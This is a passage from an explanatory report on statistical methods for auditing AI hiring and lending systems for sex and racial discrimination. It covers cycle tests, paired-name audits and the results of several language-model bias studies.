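The right-hand side is half the chance that two runs of A disagree about him. By the same reasoning, the left-hand side is no more than half the chance that two runs of B disagree about him. So if A changes its decision on 10 men between runs, and B on 12, the auditor should expect at most about five men whom only B accepts. Small counts vary a lot, so eight would not be surprising. Thirty would mean that B is more likely than A to accept some of the men, even though A is more lenient with men overall.

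### Comparing the groups

Suppose an auditor puts 500 men and 500 women to both systems twice and gets these counts:

| | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | A's two runs differ | B's two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Women | 5 | 41 | 11 | 9 |

Noise can explain the disagreements in the less common direction. There are four among the men, where the limit is about five, and five among the women, where the limit is about four and a half. The auditor would have to remove nine cases in total to eliminate the cycles within the groups, and 45 to eliminate those in the pooled record, where each system must have a single cut-off for everybody.

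The auditor then tests whether A really is more lenient with men. If the two systems were equally lenient, each discordant case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fifty coin tosses split 46 to 4, or more unevenly, less than once in a million attempts. A split at least as uneven as the women's 41 to 5 also has a chance of less than one in a million. This is McNemar's test, and Weng and colleagues use a similar one to see whether changes in a model's verdicts mostly go one way.

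Showing a reversal requires a convincing result in both groups. At the usual 5% level, this takes at least six discordant cases in each group, because six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five tosses about 6%. Deb and Renou's example has one discordant case in each group.

Fisher's exact test compares the groups directly, testing whether the direction of disagreement depends on the applicant's group. It can find a difference even when there is no reversal. If the disagreements split 60 to 4 among men and 8 to 4 among women, the groups differ by more than chance would usually produce, but A is the more lenient system in both. The difference may arise because fewer women fall between the two cut-offs. The auditor should use Fisher's test as a supplement and base any claim of a reversal on the separate tests.

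If the split is 46 to 4 among men but 40 to 35 among women, and the systems seldom change their own decisions, noise can explain the cycles among men but not among women. Deb and Renou associate this pattern with statistical discrimination. The two systems then do not rank women in the same way, so it matters little which one is more lenient with them.

If an auditor tests many pairs of systems, some will probably look suspicious by chance. The auditor can choose one pair in advance or require stronger evidence for each. Bommasani and colleagues made this kind of correction when they tested hundreds of job positions for adverse impact.

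### When random errors mislead

Within any group, the number of cases that only A accepts minus the number that only B accepts equals A's acceptances minus B's, because the cases that both accept cancel out. The direction of disagreement therefore shows only which system accepts more of the group, and random errors can change which one does.

Suppose a group has N applicants, and A would accept S_A of them if it made no errors. If A reverses its decision at random in a share e of cases, it accepts on average

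(1 − e) × S_A + e × (N − S_A)

If B has the same error rate, the expected difference between their acceptances is

(1 − 2e) × (S_A − S_B)

This has the same sign as S_A − S_B as long as e is below one half, so equal error rates shrink the difference but cannot reverse its expected direction. The two systems' errors need not be independent of each other, because only the totals matter. This helps because Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often err together.

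In practice, errors are more common in borderline cases than in clear ones. The conclusion still holds if both systems' scores are equally noisy, because the system with the lower cut-off is more likely to accept any given applicant.

Unequal error rates can reverse the direction. Suppose A and B have the same beliefs and the same cut-off, but A errs in 10% of cases and B never does. Suppose also that 700 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are above the cut-off.

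| | Above the cut-off | Only B accepts (A wrongly rejects) | Only A accepts (A wrongly accepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 700 | 70 | 30 |
| Women | 300 | 30 | 70 |

Random errors pull an acceptance rate towards 50%, so A accepts 66% of the men instead of 70%, and 34% of the women instead of 30%. This makes B appear more lenient with men and A with women, though neither system has used anyone's sex. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 70 to 30 less than once in 10,000 attempts, and a larger sample would make the false result look even more certain.

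Differences of this kind are realistic. If GPT-6 Luna and JEV had the same cut-off and the error rates that Ul Haq and colleagues observed (5.6% and 0.7% respectively), JEV alone would accept about 41 of these 1,000 men and Luna alone about 21. Among the women, the numbers would be reversed.

The repeated runs show the problem. In the example with 10% errors, B's decisions never change between runs, so if B were at least as likely as A to accept each man, it would accept every man A accepts. But A accepts 30 men whom B rejects. The auditor should conclude that the two systems are not comparable.

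Assigning the applicants' sex at random prevents the false reversal. The share above the cut-off is then about the same for men and women, unless a system responds to sex, so A's errors push both groups in the same direction. Taking the majority decision from several runs also reduces errors. If A errs independently in 10% of decisions, the majority of five runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. The gain is smaller for borderline applicants, whom a system may accept on nearly half its runs.

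Differences in how two systems rank applicants can mislead an auditor even when neither system makes random errors. Suppose A gives more weight to experience and B to degrees, and in this pool the men have more experience and the women have more degrees. In 100 disagreements about men, A might accept 60 of them and B the other 40, with the numbers reversed for women, even though each system applies a single cut-off to everybody. A reversal is evidence about cut-offs only if the decisions within each group are nearly nested, meaning that one system accepts almost everyone the other accepts. Splits of 46 to 4 and 5 to 41 meet that condition, but 60 to 40 and 40 to 60 would not meet it even with ten times as many cases.

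## What a positive or a null result shows

Suppose systems A and B pass all the checks and again disagree about 50 of 500 men and 46 of 500 women. A is more lenient in 46 of the disagreements about men, and B is more lenient in 41 of those about women. Then at least one system treats men and women differently relative to the other.

If the files came from real applicants, a system whose decisions differ by sex may be responding to something correlated with sex, such as career gaps, rather than to sex itself. If the auditor assigned the sexes at random, then after a positive result at least one of the tested systems must be responding to the stated sex.

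A accepts 42 more men than B (8.4% of the men) and 36 fewer women (7.2% of the women), so the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is 15.6 points more favourable to men at A than at B. As with the six applicants, the counts don't show which system is responsible or how far apart the cut-offs are. Both systems might favour men, for example A by 20 points and B by 4.4. An auditor who assigned the sexes at random can find out which system is responsible by comparing men's and women's acceptance rates within each system, but that is a separate test and doesn't need a second system.

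### Two causes with identical decisions

The cause of the difference is harder to establish than its size. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that an applicant is productive by a / b, where a is how common the applicant's file is among productive applicants and b is how common it is among unproductive ones. Two systems could agree on a / b for every file.

The first system has a cut-off of 1/2 for everybody, so it accepts anyone whose odds of being productive are above 1. Its training gives it starting odds of 1 for men and 1/2 for women, or one productive woman for every two unproductive ones. It multiplies these odds by a / b, so it accepts a man when a / b is above 1 and a woman when a / b is above 2.

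The second system starts with odds of 1 for both sexes, but its cut-off is a probability of 1/2 for men and 2/3 for women. These probabilities are equivalent to odds of 1 and 2, so this system also accepts a man when a / b is above 1 and a woman when a / b is above 2.

The two systems make the same decision on every file that anyone could submit. Economists would say that the first discriminates statistically and the second by taste, but even with unlimited queries an auditor could not tell which was which. In general, a system accepts an applicant when

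a / b > cut-off odds / prior odds

and its decisions can reveal only the ratio on the right. Each row below gives a ratio of 2 for women:

| Share of women the system expects to be productive | Cut-off for women |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 4/5 |

All four systems turn down the same women. If each system predicts that half of men will be productive and has a cut-off of 1/2 for them, the system in the first row has a more lenient cut-off for women than for men. The system in the last row predicts that a larger share of women than of men will be productive.

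The right fix depends on the cause. Retraining on data in which women succeed as often as men could correct the first system, but it would not change the second system's cut-offs.

Deb and Renou write that differences in prior beliefs and differences in preferences have distinct testable implications if the state changes from case to case. This is consistent with the example because they mean a belief that each decision-maker holds before the first case and then updates with each case. An automated system applies its training prior anew to every applicant from the group, so the prior's effect is as constant as a cut-off's.

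The same equivalence holds for any distortion that keeps the women in order. Let p be the estimate that an undistorted system would make, and suppose that for women the system acts on g(p) instead, where g is any function that rises with p. With a cut-off of c, it accepts a woman when g(p) > c, which is the same as

p > g⁻¹(c)

where g⁻¹(c) is the estimate that the distortion turns into c. For example, taking 10 points off every woman's score and applying a cut-off of 60% has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and applying a cut-off of 70%. Conversely, some distortion of this kind could produce any separate cut-off for women.

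A system that underreacts to women's files can hurt women or help them, depending on its prior odds that an applicant is strong. Suppose it uses the square root of a / b for women and a / b itself for men, with a cut-off of 1/2 and the same prior odds for everybody. If the prior odds are 1/2, so that most applicants are assumed to be weak, a man needs a / b above 2 and a woman needs it above 4. If the prior odds are 2, so that most are assumed to be strong, a man needs a / b above 1/2 and a woman needs it above only 1/4.

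When AI systems show a reversal, it is therefore safer to say that they have different effective cut-offs than to infer "taste-based" discrimination. A system's effective cut-off is the strength of file above which it accepts, whatever the reason. A trained model may not even contain a prior and a cut-off as separate parts.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like taste

Bohren and colleagues show that analysts can confuse the two causes even with much more data than this. In their model, an employer sees a noisy signal of each worker's productivity and hires if the estimated productivity is above a standard, which may differ by group. In one of their examples, the employer hires men whose signal is above 6.25 and women whose signal is above 6.75. The employer's standard for men is 6, and women's true average productivity is 4.5. Three of the many possible explanations are:

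| What the employer believes women's average to be | The employer's standard for women |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6 |

An analyst who knows the true average and assumes the employer knows it too will choose the middle row and conclude that the employer holds women to a higher standard. But an employer who applies the same standard to both sexes but badly underrates women would make exactly the same decisions.

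Bohren and colleagues also produced this mistake in an experiment. People playing employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a series of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had, if anything, done slightly better. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to have done much worse, and this error explained most of the gap. Under the usual assumption that employers' beliefs are accurate, the lower offers would look like a taste against Americans. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers to the next ten workers accordingly.

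One solution is to collect beliefs. Bohren and colleagues prove that an analyst who knows the employer's beliefs, the signals and the decisions can work out the employer's standard for each group. Scores from a lending model might serve as beliefs, though the model's designer could have built a deliberate penalty into them.

Their other solution is to vary the amount of evidence. If the employer underrates women and has a standard of 6, using four signals instead of one lowers the average signal a woman needs from 6.75 to about 6.19. If the employer thinks women are as productive as men and has a standard of 6.4, the average falls only to about 6.49. More evidence reduces the influence of the employer's belief but does not change the standard. The extra signals must be of the same kind, such as more customer reviews. Adding education to a test score would not work, because the employer may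 trust each kind of evidence differently for men and women.

This second method depends on productivity being a matter of degree. In Deb and Renou's main model, an applicant is either productive or not, and more evidence doesn't help distinguish the two imaginary systems. Each new item multiplies the odds, and both systems accept a woman as soon as the combined a / b passes 2, whether she has one strong reference or five weak ones.

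Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives another set of conditions under which an analyst can separate mistaken beliefs from a preference for one group. The analyst must see how often the employer makes each choice from many different menus of options, and how the work turned out. An auditor who has only one yes or no per file lacks both kinds of data.

### Asking a language model what it believes

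An auditor testing a language model, rather than a log of old decisions, could ask the model in a separate conversation how likely each applicant is to do the job well, and then find the lowest stated probability at which it accepts men and the lowest at which it accepts women. If it accepts both from 60% upwards but gives women lower probabilities, the difference in its decisions seems to come from its probability estimates. If it accepts men from 50% and women from 65%, the difference seems to come from its cut-offs.

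How useful this is depends on whether the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on simplified medical diagnoses. Without assuming any particular utility function, they asked whether a nearly rational decision-maker who held the stated probabilities could have made the model's decisions. The stated probabilities did not fully capture the information that the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

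*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates decision thresholds from stated probabilities and finds that in weaker models the thresholds change between wordings that should be equivalent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but mostly did not use them when deciding whether to answer.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence in an answer was a much better predictor of whether it would later stand by the answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. If stated probabilities about applicants behave in the same way, a model with a stricter cut-off for women may also report lower probabilities for women, and a difference in cut-offs would look like a difference in beliefs. The problem may be smaller in hiring, because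 confidence in one's own answer differs from a forecast about a job applicant, but an auditor can't assume so. Stated beliefs are useful supporting evidence about a strong model, but they don't settle the cause.

### Goals and ways of reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a more general version of the problem, in which a machine tries to learn what a person wants by watching the person act. They describe the person with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any behaviour fits any reward function if the observer may choose the planner freely, because the observer can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

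The same lending record could come from a lender who is trying to find reliable borrowers, or from one who is trying to find unreliable borrowers but whose reasoning is reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is barely more complex than the first, because reversing both the goal and the reasoning adds almost nothing to the length of the description. They also argue that some degenerate explanations, such as a lender who wants nothing and happens to act this way, are simpler than any sensible account. More data would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the lender would do in every situation.

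This goes further than the equivalence between priors and cut-offs, which holds even for systems that follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Without assuming that a lender follows Bayes' rule, an auditor could not even conclude that the lender prefers borrowers who repay.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an observer who starts with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

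A software auditor can sometimes get the missing assumption from documents. Suppose they show that two employers buy the same score from one vendor and let the software decide without human review. The scores can't differ between the employers, so a reversal must come from the cut-offs. At least one employer therefore has different cut-offs for men and women, which justifies the label "taste-based".

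If the configuration files instead show that each system applies a single cut-off to everybody, a reversal must come from the scores. The more likely cause is expectations about women, whether accurate or mistaken, although a vendor may have lowered women's scores on purpose.

Two language models that answer yes or no fit neither case, because they share no score and no file records their cut-offs. The auditor can report the reversal but cannot determine its cause.

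### Biases that both systems share

A null result is easier to misread than a reversal. Suppose two lenders use software that takes 10 points off every woman's score. Lender A's cut-off is 50% and lender B's is 60%. They assess 100 men and 100 women, and in each group the true chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| | A accepts | B accepts | Only A accepts | Only B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
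| Men | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Women | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

There are no cycles, and A is the more lenient lender in both groups. Yet each lender rejects ten women it would have accepted if they had been men.

More generally, suppose A takes dA points off women's scores and B takes off dB. If A has the lower cut-off for men, the order reverses for women only when

dA − dB > B's cut-off − A's cut-off

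In this example, the order of leniency reverses only if A's penalty exceeds B's by more than 10 points. Penalties of 12 points at A and 0 at B would reverse it, given enough cases, but penalties of 30 and 25 would not. The test can therefore detect a mild bias at one lender and miss severe bias at both. Extra bias at B, the stricter lender, never reverses the order. If B deducted 40 points and A none, B would reject every woman, and A would still be the more lenient lender with both sexes.

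When two employers use the same model, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data, the two penalties are equal. Studies of hiring suggest that even separately trained language models are often biased in the same direction. All 20 alignment-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women over otherwise identical men, and all but two favoured Black candidates over white ones. An auditor who compared two of these models would have a good chance of a null result on sex or race. Disability is a better candidate for the cycle test, because some of the models favoured disabled applicants and others penalised them.

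Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after the later stages of training. Those stages raised the average correlation between two models' biases by 0.09, and the correlation between their judgements apart from demographic bias by 0.38. As models agree more on who is qualified, they come closer to the common ranking that the cycle test requires, but they also share more of the bias that it can't detect. For 17.3% of applicants, at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the competing candidate after the later training, up from 5.6% before it. The figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and was highest among older applicants.

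Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared human ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions with ratings from 20 models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors, measured as differences from the human ratings, was about 0.65. It was higher for more accurate pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judged the quality of other models' answers. It reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

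The errors in models' probability estimates are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A larger panel of models does not guarantee variety. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 3.3% of questions in one set, about 30 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation between pairs.

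The hiring experiments are more direct evidence of a shared bias against a group than shared mistakes on exam questions or forecasts are. When an auditor compares two language models and gets a null result, a shared bias is therefore a realistic explanation.

A difference can also exist inside a model without showing in its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes internal signals of an applicant's expertise that change a model's hiring rate when researchers strengthen or weaken them. These signals differed between demographic groups even where the models' behaviour did not directly show it. A null result therefore cannot rule out an internal difference, though such a difference may never affect a real applicant.

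### How to word the finding

The wordings below assume that the systems passed the checks and that the auditor assigned the sexes at random. With real applicants, the auditor should add that a system may be responding to something associated with sex rather than to sex itself.

| Result | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| The order of leniency reverses, and noise can explain any cycles within the groups | "Compared with B, A favours men. At least one of the two systems treats men and women differently. The test does not show which one, or why." |
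| The same, and both employers let one vendor's score decide | "At least one employer applies different cut-offs to men and women." |
| The same, and records confirm that each system has a single cut-off | "At least one system scores men and women differently. The test does not show whether its scores are accurate." |
| Noise can explain the cycles among men but not those among women | "The systems rank women differently. Statistical discrimination by at least one of them is a possible cause." |
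| Noise cannot explain the cycles in either group | "The systems rank applicants differently, so this test cannot assess discrimination." |
| The same system is clearly more lenient in both groups | "The test found no reversal between A and B. Either or both may still discriminate." |
| Either group has fewer than six discordant cases | "The test was inconclusive." |

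## Testing one system by changing the applicant's group

An auditor who can submit cases to a system can test it without a second system for comparison. In a paired-application test, the auditor submits two versions of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and checks whether the system decides them differently.

The cycle test needs a common ranking because two systems may evaluate the same file differently. A paired test gives one system the same qualifications twice, changing only the group signal. If the system accepts one copy and rejects the other, the cause is either the group signal or random variation in its decisions.

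A paired test can also reveal a bias that several systems share. The cycle test detects no bias in the two lenders that deduct 10 points from every woman's score and have cut-offs of 50% and 60%. In a paired test, the lender with the 50% cut-off accepts the man's copy and rejects the woman's whenever the file deserves a score between 50% and 60%. The other lender does the same between 60% and 70%.

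As with the cycle test, a consistent difference between the copies does not reveal its cause.

The system also has to stay the same between its decisions on the two copies, although random variation does less harm here than in the cycle test. Suppose a system ignores names and accepts a certain file with probability a. The chance that it accepts only the man's copy is a × (1 − a), and the chance that it accepts only the woman's copy is the same. Random errors therefore add about equally to both counts and create no false gap on average. A software update partway through the test could still create one, so the auditor should submit the copies of each file close together and in random order.

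### From field experiments to language models

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, from a base of 6.5% for the résumés with Black names.

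Kline, Rose and Walters used the method on a much larger scale in 2022, in the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalyzed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 percentage points after adjustment for employer and occupation.

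A recruiter would probably notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names. A language model that judges each copy separately will not, so the auditor can submit exact copies:

1. Collect files for the job, both strong and weak. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, include unqualified candidates so that the audit can catch a system that wrongly promotes people as well as one that wrongly demotes them.
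2. Copy each file and change only the group signal. Draw names from a long list, so that the result does not depend on a few of them.
3. Check by computer that nothing else differs between the copies.
4. Submit each copy in its own conversation, with the employer's usual instructions and settings.
5. Count the discordant pairs, in which the system accepts one copy and rejects the other.
6. Resubmit some copies unchanged, to see how often the decision changes when the name does not.

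McNemar's test, which can show whether one of two systems is more lenient, works equally well on two versions of a file. Let b be the number of pairs in which the system accepts only the White-coded copy, and c the number in which it accepts only the Black-coded copy. Then

gap in acceptance rates = (b − c) / number of pairs

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the name made no difference on average, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Pairs in which both copies succeed or both fail do not affect χ², because they do not show which name the system favours.

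### Fourteen models and the same applicants

Gao and colleagues ran this test on fourteen language models from eight providers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the companies in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in first and last names. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero and turned off reasoning.

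These are the results for seven of the models. A positive gap favours White-coded names.

| Model | Accepts | Gap (points) | Accepts only the White-coded copy | Accepts only the Black-coded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
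| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, χ² is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are not significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

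The results for sex are similar. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs of men and women for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

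Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected models' bias and later brought some models back towards neutrality. Wang and colleagues' experiments support the first part, since alignment-trained models favoured women and Black candidates. But a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a change between generations. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) cites separate audits of two models released that year, in which GPT-4 rated minority applicants lower and Claude 2 favoured them.

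A system with a small gap can also change many decisions when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap, yet it decided the two copies differently in 2,803 pairs. Since it accepted only 13% of applicants, roughly 45% of those it accepted would have been rejected under the other name. Perhaps particular names affect its decisions in ways that cancel out across the groups, or perhaps its answers vary between runs. Gao and colleagues treat answers at a temperature of zero as fixed, but Keita and colleagues warn that this setting does not guarantee identical answers.

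Small gaps take large samples to detect. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap, and about 6,500 for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Submitting that many pairs is affordable with most language models but could be difficult with an employer's live application form.

### What the cycle test could add

GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B are a poor pair for the cycle test, even though they have opposite biases. GPT-3.5-turbo accepts 91% of applicants and Llama accepts 42%. GPT-3.5-turbo is therefore far more lenient with both races, so the order of the two models cannot reverse from one race to the other.

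Suppose the auditor adjusted the instructions until each model accepted half of all applicants, and the racial gaps stayed the same.

| | White-coded names accepted | Black-coded names accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-3.5-turbo would now be more lenient with White-coded names and Llama with Black-coded names, which is the reversal the cycle test is designed to detect. But the models would also disagree for other reasons. If they disagreed about 200 of 1,000 White-coded applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo would be the more lenient model for about 113 of them and Llama for the other 87, and these numbers would be reversed for Black-coded applicants. Such an even split would mean that the models rank applicants differently, so the auditor could not attribute the reversal to their cut-offs.

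The cycle test would find even less in two newer models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both favour Black-coded names, by 0.61 and 0.70 points. GPT-4o-mini's overall acceptance rate is about two points higher, so it is more lenient for both groups. The cycle test would therefore report no reversal, while the paired test detects both biases.

An auditor who can change names therefore learns more from the paired test, while the cycle test is more useful when the auditor cannot change the files.

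### A mortgage audit that changes the neighbourhood

An applicant's neighbourhood can signal their group, just as a name can. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood on real American mortgage applications from 2023. They started with denied applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Then they copied each application, giving the copy the details of a mostly White area with similar incomes in the same metropolitan region.

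Four small open models decided 8,373 pairs of loan applications from five states. Within each pair, the applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and only the area's income relative to the region and the percentage of its residents who belonged to minorities changed. The models chose reasons for each denial from the nine standard codes that American lenders report.

Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 15 combinations of state and minority group separately:

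| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Combinations with a significant gap in denials | Combinations with a significant gap in the number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34% of the same applications when they came from mostly White areas.

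Mistral-7B would pass most audits of its decisions, but the reasons it gave for denials differed between Hispanic and White areas. When it denied both an application from a Hispanic area of New York and its copy from a White area, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the copy. It cited "other", which doesn't tell an applicant what to fix, for 51% of the originals and 8% of the copies. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

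Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly raised Qwen's. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points.

These gaps may be larger than real lenders would see, because the prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also tested only models with 7–8 billion parameters, and they used one chat format for all of them instead of each model's own. The area's income changed slightly along with its racial makeup, so income could explain a small part of the difference. The audit is still good evidence that a model can react to race without being given any information about the applicant's own race.

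### Why audits reach different conclusions

Some audits find opposite biases in the same model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, the same 120 résumés under men's and women's names. They asked in separate conversations how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire the applicant, and what to pay. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an identical man, but most offered women less money. The pay gap was usually small, averaging under three cents on the dollar across industries for each model.

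Keita and colleagues tested five models on 2,484 résumés and also found lower salary estimates for women. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the average estimate was 1–3% higher for the man's version of the résumé. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions.

Part of this difference comes from the wording of the files. Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's, because people often describe men and women in these ways. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. An auditor who changes both together cannot attribute the whole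 gap to the applicant's sex.

A model's ratings of applicants can also depend on the job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well jobs suited otherwise identical candidates. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive", women averaged 6.7 and men 6.9. With words such as "supportive", women averaged 7.5 and men 7.1. The advertisement had a significant effect on women's scores but not on men's. The two sets of advertisements were also for different jobs, but the effect on women's scores remained when the models saw the job descriptions without the titles.

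With advertisements that stressed diversity, White candidates averaged 7.2 and Black candidates 8.5. With advertisements that stressed "cultural fit", both averaged about 6.2. An audit that used only one kind of advertisement could therefore have found either a large racial gap or almost none.

Models can also prefer women when the whole application is in a language other than English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in Japanese with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women's names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points out of 10. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference, while instructing the models to ignore sex had little effect.

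Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and hospital patients. The applications differed only in the name, and the models rated them, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap between Black- and White-coded names in yes-or-no decisions was within about half a point of zero.

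| Audit | What differs between versions | What the model decides | Whom the models favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Interview, yes or no | White and male names in the oldest model, Black and female names in most later ones |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Name or pronouns | Hiring and pay | Women in hiring, men in pay |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Salary | Men |
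| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated sex or race | Score from 1 to 10 | Depends on the advertisement |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese first name | Score from 1 to 10 | Women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No clear preference |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Mortgage and reasons for denial | Mostly White areas |

Most of these results can be true at once, because the audits measured different things in different models. A model could learn from its training data that women earn less and still learn, during alignment training, to avoid rejecting them. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is probably due partly to newer models, but they also used only 12 basic profiles for each field, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements. Nobody has run all the designs on the same models, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

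An auditor should test the decision that the employer delegates to the system, because a system that passes when tested on interview decisions may still fail when tested on salaries.

### Objections to changing a name

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, warns that the names in name-based audits signal social class as well as race or sex, and that its own Hispanic-coded names do not isolate race. If a model rejects "Lakisha" more often than "Emily", it may be responding partly to the income or education it associates with each name.

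A test's result can also depend on how it signals the applicant's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for health, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Names produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and labels often produced larger differences, sometimes in opposite directions.

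The test is still useful, although this limits what an auditor can conclude. Rejecting real applicants because of their names harms them, whatever the model associates with those names. The auditor should describe the result as a response to the names tested, use many names, and repeat the test with another signal of the applicant's group. If stating the applicant's sex produces a gap similar to the one produced by changing names, sex is the more likely cause.

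Test prompts may also not resemble real use. The job advertisements in Gao and colleagues' prompts gave only the company, job title, location and date. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

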